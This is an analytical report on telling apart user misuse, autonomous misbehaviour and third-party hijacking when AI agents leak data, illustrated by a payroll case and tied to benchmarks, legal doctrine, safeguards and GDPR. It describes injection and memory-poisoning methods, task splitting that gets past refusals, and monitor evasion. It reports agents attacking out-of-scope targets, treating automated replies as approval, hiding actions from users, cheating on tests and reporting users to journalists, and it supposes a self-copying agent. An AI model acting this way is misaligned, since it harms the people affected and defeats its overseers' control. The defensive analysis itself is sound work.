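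Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, stresses that the doctrine of innocent agency makes the instigator the perpetrator, not an accessory. The instigator need not be present either. In *Bailey v. Commonwealth* (1985, reproduced by Justia), the defendant argued that police officers had fired the fatal shots while he was at home two miles away. The Virginia court replied that someone who commits a crime through an unwitting agent is a principal in the first degree, or main offender.

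On this reasoning, the stranger is the offender in the invoice case because he intended the leak, his text caused it, and taking the file himself would presumably have been an offence.

It is less clear that the doctrine covers software. The Australian section refers to the conduct of "another person", and an AI agent is not a person. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, suggested that an AI program could count as an innocent agent, with its programmer or user as the offender. The stranger is neither, but the same reasoning would apply to him. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes current law as treating an AI system like any other property, an instrument with no guilty mind. If so, a prosecutor may not need the doctrine, because the stranger could be treated as having committed the offence himself, using the AI agent as a tool.

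Both approaches require a person with a guilty mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user and the developer intended no crime, and the agent is not a legal person, so Krook finds a "responsibility gap". Krook also lists third-party attacks as a cause of such behaviour, but the gap is smaller there because the attacker has criminal intent. The pension consultant's email fits Krook's description better than these attacks do, if it was an offence at all.

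### Acting beyond one's authority

Agency law governs people who agree to act on behalf of others and the authority they are given. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), that authority covers what the principal asked for and whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Someone told to send a document overnight for at most $100 may choose the courier, but if he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

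An outsider can sometimes hold the principal to an agent's act that went beyond this authority. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the principal's words or conduct must have suggested to the outsider that the agent had authority, and the outsider must have reasonably relied on that. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) adds that such questions depend on what the outsider knows about the relationship. The stranger knew that the manager had authorised nothing, so he could hardly use this rule.

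To clear up a pension mismatch, the assistant might reasonably ask the consultant a question, but hardly send him the bank details of 240 people. Agency law would therefore group this email with the one to the stranger, since both were outside the assistant's authority. The departing manager's case differs because the assistant did what she asked, and she exceeded her own authority. Criminal law would instead group her with the stranger, since both meant harm, and would probably find no offender in the consultant's case.

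Scholars mostly treat agency law as a guide for software and do not claim that it applies directly. Riedl and Desai point out that human agents, unlike programs, consent to the relationship and face penalties if they misbehave. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, suggests that a comparable rule could impose liability on those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would test whether an act fell within the agent's "configured scope". In the payroll case, however, the configuration allowed all three emails, so the test would distinguish between them only if the scope also depended on the task the manager had set.

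### Planted text that arrives indirectly

Suppose the manager copies the invoice into the chat window herself, without noticing the white text. Dong and colleagues define a direct prompt injection as one that appears in the user's prompt, so by their definition this one is direct. In *AgentCanary*, a set of security tests for agents, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also have a class for attacks that arrive through the user's messages, but they assume the user is malicious.

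The manager is a second innocent agent, like the nurse who kept the poison without knowing what it was. Her involvement changes only who carried out the act, because she delivered the text to the assistant. The aim is still the stranger's, so this is still third-party hijacking if we classify it by who planted the instruction. It looks like user misuse only if we classify it by where the text appeared.

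Memory complicates things more, because the planted text and the harmful act can be weeks apart. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes this formally for an agent that works in numbered sessions. After session t, the agent updates its memory, and before each session it retrieves what seems relevant:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ) and cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ).

The agent's memory system saves selected information from each session and retrieves some of it for each new task. The attacker adds text once, to something the agent reads in an early session, and changes nothing afterwards. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's objective in a later session.

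In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues used documents and web pages to plant false memories about a user. GPT-5.5 saved them up to 99.8 per cent of the time, and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95 per cent. An assistant that saves a false memory may never act on it, so these figures overstate the danger. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports another set of tests, in which about half of the attacks succeeded on average. It also notes that agents retrieve stored entries without checking where they came from.

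Suppose the invoice makes the assistant remember a false email address for the company's accountant. Three weeks later, the manager asks it to send the accountant the payroll file. This changes the answer about authority, because the manager did ask for the file to be sent, though not to the stranger. The log of that session would contain no text from an outsider, so the security officer might record the leak as autonomous misbehaviour. If the officer traced the address back to the invoice, she would see that the leak served the stranger's aim and was closer to hijacking. Even then, the case doesn't fit perfectly, because the assistant remembered a false fact and not an instruction.

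### Harmless requests and harmless documents

An agent can also misread a document that nobody planted. Suppose an old memo says that consultants may have payroll records on request, and the assistant takes this as permission to send out the current file. Nobody had a harmful aim, but the assistant acted without authority because the memo's permission did not cover what it did. This is autonomous misbehaviour, although the term seems harsh for a misreading.

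In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents legitimate tasks with limits, such as sorting a mailbox without deleting messages. In some runs, the software summarised the agent's earlier steps and left out the limits. When the limits were missing and the agent had a tool that let it cross them, it did so in 55 per cent of runs in the main experiment. Agents rarely crossed the limits when only one of these conditions held, and never did so once the limits were restored.

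The experiment involved no attacker and no planted text. It shows what happens when an agent loses sight of a prohibition, which is close to wrongly believing it has permission. Ying and colleagues call the result "loss of control", a term they use for any unauthorised effect outside the agent. The International AI Safety Report sets a much higher threshold for the term.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looks at harmless-sounding requests more broadly. Its benchmark, OS-BLIND, has 300 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. In 159 of them, the danger comes from what the agent encounters, such as a phishing page or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, it comes from what the agent does, such as forwarding someone outside the organisation a document that contains passwords.

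Two experts wrote the tasks by hand, and annotators specified what would count as harm. Submitting personal information on a phishing page counted, but only opening the page did not. A language model judged most of the runs, and its verdicts closely matched human experts' in a check on two systems. Each agent tried each task three times, and Ding and colleagues counted the attack as successful if any attempt caused harm.

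By this measure, most of the agents failed on more than 90 per cent of tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed on 73 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus on 48 per cent. On the 25 tasks about data exfiltration, they failed on 92 and 44 per cent respectively. The measure counts the worst of three attempts, so these rates are higher than they would be for a single run. Opus failed all three times on 89 tasks, or about 30 per cent. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

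Some agents failed because they ran a setup script without reading it. Others identified the harmful content but did not treat it as a reason to stop. Opus, for example, read an abusive message and then forwarded it. When the researchers reworded the requests to make the harmful purpose explicit, the agents caused harm much less often.

Every request sounds harmless, but the tasks differ in who, if anyone, intends harm. The tasks with misleading pop-ups are hijackings, because an attacker is using the pop-ups to try to instruct the agent. When an agent forwards a document containing passwords, nobody need intend any harm, so that is autonomous misbehaviour. A user who politely asks an agent to forward abuse may well want the harm, and that would be misuse. Many of these tasks therefore fit into the three categories, but we cannot tell which category applies from the wording of the request.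 Phishing pages are harder to place, because they can deceive an agent without giving it any instruction.

OS-BLIND also shows that the answer about what a model knew can change when several agents share a task. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate rose to 92.7 per cent when GPT-5 divided up the work and gave it one piece at a time. The researchers then retested Sonnet on 43 tasks it had consistently refused when working alone. It caused harm in 27.9 per cent of them when given the original requests, and in 79.1 per cent when given the same work as a list of small steps.

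Krook describes the same problem with people whom an AI agent hires online. One buys fertiliser, another a backpack and a third tickets to a sporting event, and none knows about the planned bombing. Dividing up a task can similarly turn a model into an innocent agent, even if the model would have refused the whole task.

### Instructions from another agent

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* says the agents had open internet access and some safety filters disabled, and took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, apparently believing it was part of the test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent also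 planted a prompt injection for AI coding assistants that might review its code. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

If a coding assistant had obeyed the injection, its user would have called this a hijacking. AISI would have called it autonomous misbehaviour by Mythos 5, since the testers had not told the model to attack this project. Both would be correct, because the user would be describing the coding assistant and AISI would be describing Mythos 5. But the answer about aim would change, because no person wanted the harm. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, there would then be no guilty person to trace the act back to.

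A model can also plant an instruction that it later reads itself. Some OpenAI models planted injections in their own summaries, and one of them wrote that it did not "answer to corporations or governments". Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this made no observable difference to the model's behaviour. No outsider was involved, so the case could only be classed as autonomous misbehaviour.

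### Attacks without a planted instruction

The payroll assistant with a supplier's backdoor, which had no clear place among the three sources of harm, does not fit misuse, misbehaviour or hijacking either. The supplier planned the leak, perhaps years before it happened. The phrase that triggers the leak need not be an instruction, and the person who types it may be innocent. The leak is not misuse by the user, and it is not autonomous misbehaviour, because an attacker induced it. It is also not hijacking in the usual sense, because the assistant has not read anything that tells it to leak the file, although the security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by Willison (2025), includes untrusted training data among the sources of prompt injection.

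Similar behaviour can arise without sabotage. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained on insecure code presented as educational material. These models showed almost no misalignment on standard questions, but became noticeably misaligned when a prompt resembled that educational setting. If nobody intended such a trigger, then nobody aimed the behaviour, and the case is autonomous misbehaviour again. An investigator who saw only the behaviour might not be able to tell whether someone had planted the trigger.

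In August 2026, Willison described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier decides which of the agent's commands can run. The agent downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran code that used base64, a standard Python module that depends on another called struct. The archive contained a file with the same name as struct, so Python ran the attacker's file instead. Rehberger claimed an 80 per cent success rate.

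Willison first treated this as prompt injection. A reader pointed out that the model had not followed any malicious instruction, and Willison agreed, calling it a "confused environment attack".

Here the attacker's code did the damage instead of the agent, which ran an ordinary command. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. This is an ordinary security attack, and it would count as third-party hijacking only if we widened that category to include outsiders who exploit an agent without giving it instructions.

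### An agent with its own reason to comply

An agent might recognise an injection and follow it anyway because the request suits its own aim. Suppose an agent that wants to avoid being replaced reads a planted instruction to copy its files to an outside server, and complies. The attacker and the agent both have a harmful aim, and both know what is happening. The case is both hijacking and autonomous misbehaviour, since the agent would still want to copy itself if the planted text were removed.

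The attacker would not necessarily escape blame. According to the Australian guide, a prosecutor does not have to prove that the agent was innocent, despite the name "innocent agency". But the attacker must still have caused the act, and a court might doubt this if the agent was about to do it anyway.

It would also be hard to tell such an agent from one that was simply hijacked. Dong and colleagues found cases in which a model recognised the risk in its reasoning but acted no differently. Such a model may have had no aim of its own and only failed to act on what it had noticed. Investigators could adapt Jia and colleagues' replay method by returning to the point where the agent read the injection and varying what the planted text asked for. If the agent obeyed only the requests that served its suspected aim, confusion about who was giving the instructions would be a poor explanation.

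## Whether the same tests and safeguards cover all three risks

If training a model to ignore planted text also made it refuse malicious users and keep to its task, it would matter less which of the three risks caused the payroll leak. The company could buy the model with the best test score and be better protected against all three. But if a model can do well against one risk and badly against another, the company needs a test for each, and probably different safeguards too.

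OS-Harm, a benchmark published by Kuntz and colleagues in 2025, was an early test of all three risks. Its 150 desktop tasks are divided between deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model itself. A language model judged from the record of each run whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had done anything unsafe. The agents, which ran on models such as o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, complied with many of the malicious requests and were fairly vulnerable to simple injections. They did unsafe things only occasionally when nobody was trying to make them.

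Those differences depend partly on how hard the researchers made each set of tasks. A blatant request is easier to refuse than a subtle one, so a high failure rate for misuse does not show that misuse is the greater danger. A more informative question is whether the models that do best against one risk also do best against the others.

### Whether the rankings agree

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve models on four existing benchmarks. AgentHarm consists of harmful requests from users, while AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test injection. ODCV-Bench measures how often an agent under pressure to reach a target breaks legal or ethical constraints to do so, which comes close to autonomous misbehaviour. The table shows the published scores for seven of the models, with higher scores being less safe in every column.

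| Model | Harmful requests (AgentHarm) | Injection (AgentDojo) | Injection (InjecAgent) | Broken constraints (ODCV-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

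Li and colleagues measured how closely the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The result was 0.10, no better than chance. On this evidence, a buyer could not infer anything about the other risks from a good score against one.

But the AgentDojo column looks wrong, and the conclusion depends on it. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro supposedly obeyed every planted instruction in AgentDojo and none in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues suggest that very capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones, but then these agents should have failed InjecAgent too. The score is 1 minus a figure called "security". If that figure counted successful attacks instead of failed ones, the scores are reversed. Li and colleagues did check that models ranked in much the same order across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces,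 but this error would reverse the order in all of them.

For the eleven models with complete scores, W is about 0.15 with the column as printed and about 0.45 with it reversed, calculated from the rounded figures without correcting for ties. Much of the agreement in the reversed case comes from Grok 4.20, which would then have the worst score of the eleven on every benchmark. Without that model, W falls to about 0.26.

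Some disagreements remain whichever way the column is read. Llama 4 Maverick was by far the easiest model to hijack in InjecAgent, yet it broke constraints less often than any other model except Claude Opus 4.6. If the column is reversed, Gemini 3.1 Pro never obeyed a planted instruction in either test but had the second-highest rate of broken constraints. Some models are probably more careful than others in general, but that is not enough to predict how a given model will handle a given risk.

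### The models of late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three risks. Astra refused more jailbreaks. In OpenAI's automated tests, resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so the failure rate fell to about an eighteenth of its previous level. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, its monitors flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often with Astra as with Sol.

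Britain's AISI got a very different result for one kind of autonomous misbehaviour. It gave the models a simulated security test and watched for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked others.

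AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. Even so, the model had become much harder for outsiders to hijack but more likely to attack outsiders without being asked.

Later releases also improved on some tests and did worse on others. Anthropic reported in its system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that system card, the model's resistance to indirect injection had improved, and its alignment scores were better than Mythos 5's but slightly worse than Opus 5's. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but had become easier to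 jailbreak, which OpenAI partly corrected by adjusting what the model refuses.

Each developer writes its own tests, so these reports don't help much in comparing one company's models with another's. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. One measures cheating, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. That is a form of autonomous misbehaviour, but very different from emailing a payroll file to a pension consultant. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of cases, and that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent.

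Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted injection best. Attackers who had up to 15 tries compromised them 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's models were close behind. The two Gemini models must have ranked eighth or lower on cheating.

The rankings agree more closely on the weakest models. Open-weight models from Nvidia and Moonshot, which anyone can download and run, were among those that cheated most. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was also the easiest to hijack, at 94.3 per cent, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7 per cent. A buyer could use either test to rule out the weakest models but would need both to choose among the strongest.

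Small differences between the leading models may not mean much. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution in comparing models' results against Shade, Gray Swan's automated injection attacker, because Gray Swan trained it against Claude models. If the tracker used Shade, it may understate how well Claude resists injection compared with Gemini.

Two tests of the same risk can also disagree. CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, put the chance of cheating at 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the next most honest model, Muse Spark 1.3, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Any OpenAI model in that ranking must have scored at least 39 per cent, yet a newer OpenAI model led Gray Swan's ranking a few weeks later. So when a test of cheating and a test of injection rank models differently, some of the difference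 may come from the choice of tests.

Misuse results are even harder to compare with the others because misuse tests sometimes use a different unit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by how much money an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. That amount can't sensibly be converted into the percentage of invoices whose planted instructions an agent obeys.

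### Attackers who adapt

Even within one risk, a model's score depends heavily on who is attacking it. In January 2025 CAISI published tests of an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated office. The best of the existing attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time. (It would be surprising if Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, had really obeyed every injection in the same benchmark.)

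CAISI then brought in specialists from AISI to help it attack the model. They developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks, developed only on office tasks, also worked in simulated travel, banking and Slack settings.

Both tests used the same model. It had done much better than the previous version against known attacks, and the 11 per cent reflected that improvement. But real attackers can write new attacks, and the improvement helped far less against those.

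CAISI also tried the attacks repeatedly on five harmful tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57 per cent on a single attempt to 80 per cent after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the rate would have come close to 100 per cent, so some tasks probably stayed hard however often CAISI tried. The tasks also differed greatly in seriousness. One was to send an innocuous email to a stranger, and another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The average is therefore a poor measure of danger, and CAISI advises looking at the results for each task.

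Gray Swan later ran a much larger public competition with AISI and several AI developers, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, with at least one success against every model.

Each participant saw a conversation in which an agent was working on a harmless task, and could write part of something the agent was about to read, such as an email or a code comment. In one scenario, the agent was checking for urgent emails, and the participant had to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In nearly all the scenarios, the participant also had to make the agent hide the harmful action from its user. A program usually checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the agent's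 final answer revealed it.

The same data can make a model look very safe or rather unsafe. These are three measures for the models with the lowest and highest success rates:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of 37 scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% | 100% |
| Share of successes when researchers replayed 2,679 attacks that had worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

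An employer whose assistant reads random spam might care most about the first row, but one with a determined enemy should look at the second, because that enemy needs only one attack that works. The ranking of the models can also change between tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the weakest model in the competition, but two others did worse when the researchers replayed the successful attacks.

These figures do not measure how likely a real agent is to leak something. Participants knew the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause, unlike a stranger sending an invoice. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks that have only one turn to work. They did not study attackers who could respond to the agent's actions.

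The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while none of those that had beaten the weak model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attacker could therefore develop attacks on the most resistant model available and then use them against other models.

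General capability did not reliably protect a model. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between attack success rates and scores on a test of scientific knowledge, which could easily have been due to chance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise notes that models differed sharply in ways that their capability did not consistently explain.

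A departing manager whose request is refused can adapt too, by rewording it at once. A stranger who plants text may never see what the agent did with it, but he can test it on his own copy of the product. When an agent writes to a pension consultant by itself, nobody is searching for its weak points, so an average over ordinary work is a reasonable guide to how often such actions will happen. OpenAI's measures for GPT-6 Astra partly reflect this difference. For jailbreaks over several turns, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every one of an attacker's attempts, while for misalignment it counts flags over thousands of ordinary tasks. However, the figure of 99.79 per cent for injection is an average over attacks, so it does not show whether a few attacks always work.

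Tests of autonomous misbehaviour have their own weakness, because the model may realise it is being tested and behave better than usual. Both OpenAI and AISI name this as a limitation of their results.

### What each safeguard acts on

The safeguards differ in what they try to change. Some act on the user, some on the model's choices, and others on the planted text or on the actions the agent can take. Applied to the three explanations of the payroll leak, they compare roughly as follows:

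| Safeguard | Acts on | Departing manager | Pension consultant | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and account bans | The user | Helps if her request looks harmful | No help | No help |
| Alignment training | The model's own choices | Some help | Helps | Some help |
| Ranking instructions by source | Planted text | No help | No help | Helps, but not reliably |
| Separating plans from untrusted data | Planted text | No help | No help | Helps |
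| Narrow permissions | The agent's access | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Confirmation by the user | The outgoing message | No help | Helps if she pays attention | Helps if she pays attention |
| Confirmation by someone else | The outgoing message | Helps | Helps | Helps |

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra are similar. The model can refuse more requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI trained it against an automated attacker called GPT-Red to make it more resistant to planted text. A separate system monitors it for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools.

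Training against one risk sometimes helps with another. Misuse and injection both involve someone choosing words to make a model do what it should not, and when OpenAI taught an early model to rank instructions by source, the model also became harder to jailbreak. But the benefit is uneven. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05 per cent of attacks made directly through the chat, but more often on attacks through tools and outside content. Nobody was trying to cause the email to the pension consultant, so there is no reason to expect this kind of training to prevent it.

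A plain instruction can help there. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that developers can sometimes manage cheating by telling a model to do its own work. The finance department could similarly tell its assistant never to send personal data outside the company. That might have stopped the pension email, but a model does not always keep to such limits, as GPT-6 Astra's occasional attacks outside its stated scope show.

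Safeguards can also work against each other. An assistant that ranked instructions perfectly by source would ignore the stranger's white text, but it would still send the salary file to the departing manager's private address, because she is its user and is entitled to give it orders. The better an agent is at obeying only its principals, the more its safety depends on their honesty. Training the assistant to be more suspicious of its user would help it refuse her, but too much suspicion could produce an agent like Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's tests, which emailed journalists about its users' wrongdoing.

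### CaMeL and the invoice

Ranking instructions by source still relies on the model to recognise whose words it is reading. Controls on data flow are meant to keep an agent safe even when the model gets this wrong. Dziemian and colleagues think developers need these controls as well as better training, since some attack templates worked across many scenarios and models with very small changes. In the most successful template, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. This worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

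Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) proposed one such design, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It splits the work between two language models and has ordinary software carry out the actions. In the invoice case, it would work like this:

1. The manager asks for a list of unpaid invoices and their due dates. The first model sees her request and a description of the tools, but no emails or files. It writes a short program that finds the invoices, gets the supplier, amount and due date from each, and shows her the list.
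2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line. When it opens the stranger's invoice, it records that the contents came from an outside sender.
3. To get the due date, the interpreter passes the invoice to the second model. This model reads the white text along with everything else, but it has no tools. It can only return what the program asked for, in the required form, such as a date.
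4. The interpreter puts the date in the list and keeps the record of where it came from. The program has no line that opens the payroll file or sends an email, so the assistant does neither.

Even if the white text in the invoice completely fooled the second model, the payroll file would still be safe, because the plan was finished before either model opened the invoice.

The records of origin matter when the program does have to send something. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to email the payroll file to the company's accountant, and the program looks up the address in an old email that turns out to be from the stranger. Before the email tool runs, the interpreter checks the request against rules written in advance. One rule might allow payroll data to go only to addresses that the manager typed herself or that are in the company's directory. Because this address came from the stranger's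 email, the interpreter would block the message or ask the manager about it.

CaMeL protects actions better than it protects answers. The stranger could still make the second model return a false due date or amount, which would make the manager's list wrong. A job applicant could raise his own score in the same way.

CaMeL also makes an agent less useful. In AgentDojo's tests, it completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without them. Part of the difficulty is that the first model has to plan without reading anything, so if the manager says "do whatever the auditor asks for in her email", it has almost nothing to plan with. In an office that gives its assistant many requests like this, the completion rate would fall by more than seven percentage points. Someone would also have to write and maintain the rules.

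Separating the plan from the data would not have prevented the email to the pension consultant, because the first model could itself have written a program that searched for someone who had once fixed a similar problem and sent him the file. The interpreter would still have blocked that email under the rule about payroll data, because the consultant's address came from an old thread. The same rule would have allowed the departing manager's email, since she typed the address herself. To stop her, the employer would need a stricter rule that applied to its own staff.

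### Safeguards that do not depend on the cause

Limits on what the assistant can read and where it can send payroll data apply no matter who wanted the data sent. The manager's assistant needed last month's pension deductions to clear up the mismatch, so the employer could not have denied it all access to the records. But the employer could have given it a copy without the bank details, which would have made the leak less serious whatever the explanation. The manager may still have been able to open the full file and take it herself, since limits on an agent do not restrict its user's other access to the data.

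Asking someone to confirm outgoing messages also seems to cover all three risks, but only if the right person is asked. The departing manager would confirm her own email, so an employer worried about its staff would need a second person to approve any message containing payroll data. This is slower and probably tolerable only for a few kinds of message.

The request for confirmation should also come from the harness and show the real recipient and attachment, rather than the model's description of them. Participants in Gray Swan's competition often got agents to take a harmful action and then give their users a harmless account of it. A hijacked assistant could describe the payroll email as "sending the invoice summary".

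The model also should not decide whether it has received permission. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If the harness had blocked the action until a person approved it, the model's interpretation of the reply would not have mattered.

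### One monitor for several risks

People cannot approve everything an agent does, so many developers use a guard model, or monitor, to flag anything that looks wrong. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tested whether one monitor could deal with two of the three risks, using about 6,200 artificial records of agents at work. In some records, a malicious user split a harmful project into innocent-looking steps. In others, a tool result contained a planted instruction.

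Each monitor's score is how often it rated a harmful record as more suspicious than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the intent behind it scored 0.96 on split-up misuse but only 0.52 on injection. When the monitor judged the agent's latest action instead, it scored 0.95 on misuse and 0.99 on injection.

The likely reason is that the harmless injection records also contained planted instructions, which the agent ignored while finishing its user's task. A monitor that looks for harmful content finds the same text in both sets and cannot tell them apart, while one that looks at actions detects an email to a stranger in only one set. The payroll company would want the same distinction, since an assistant that reads a malicious invoice but doesn't act on it has done nothing wrong.

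A monitor can score well and still be hard to use. Pramod and colleagues allowed false alarms on up to 10 per cent of harmless records, which could mean 50 false alarms a day in an office with 500 harmless sessions. They also checked whether the first alarm came after the agent had committed itself to something harmful but before the harm was complete. The best monitor achieved this timing in 95 per cent of harmful injection records, but none did better than about 50 per cent for split-up misuse, mostly because the alarms came too early, while the agent was still doing harmless preparation. Most monitors that judged actions also raised an alarm in 28 to 48 per cent of cases in which the agent was about to refuse.

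Pramod and colleagues argue that a monitor's job is the same wherever the danger comes from, although the benchmark did not include autonomous misbehaviour. Their approach resembles one that researchers already use against agents that might sabotage their own developers. Their expectation is reasonable, and in the payroll case all three explanations lead to the same email. But a single model wrote all the agents' actions in the benchmark, and good results there do not show how well a monitor would work against someone trying to evade it. A stranger who knows about the monitor could plant text addressed to it as well as to the agent.

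A misbehaving model might also try to avoid the monitor. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Monitors that rely on what a model writes about its plans are the most vulnerable to such evasion. An assistant that didn't write down its reasons would still have to call the email tool to send the payroll file, and a monitor that checks the recipient and the attachment could catch it then.

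## What the classification decides in incident reports and law

The payroll company's security officer may have to report the leak before she knows what caused it. Some rules apply to any leak of personal data, so the cause hardly matters, but under others it can determine whether she has to report the leak at all.

### A personal data breach

If the company is in Europe, the most urgent rule is in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). It defines a personal data breach as a "breach of security" that leads to results such as the unauthorised disclosure of personal data.

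The invoice case clearly fits the definition of a personal data breach. The consultant's email is less obvious, because nobody attacked anything. *What is a personal data breach?*, from Poland's data protection authority (UODO), lists three conditions, one of which is that someone violated the rules on data security. An employer could hardly escape the reporting duty by arguing that nobody violated a rule because it had none about what its assistant could send. The definition covers accidents as well as unlawful acts, and the GDPR separately requires security measures that suit the risk, so the employer would be relying on its own neglect of that requirement.

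A regulator would probably call what the departing manager did an unauthorised disclosure. The GDPR forbids staff to process personal data except on their employer's instructions, and her employer never told her to send the payroll file to a private address. Her case is open to a different objection, because she was entitled to open the file and no safeguard failed when she did. According to Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)*, a person can process data unlawfully without causing a data breach if there is no security incident.

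So all three are probably breaches. The cause matters more in deciding whom to tell. The employer must notify the authority, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the employees if the risk to them is high. A stranger who stole bank details probably intends to use them, whereas the pension consultant never asked for the file and may agree to delete it. The employer need not tell its staff if later measures have made a high risk unlikely.

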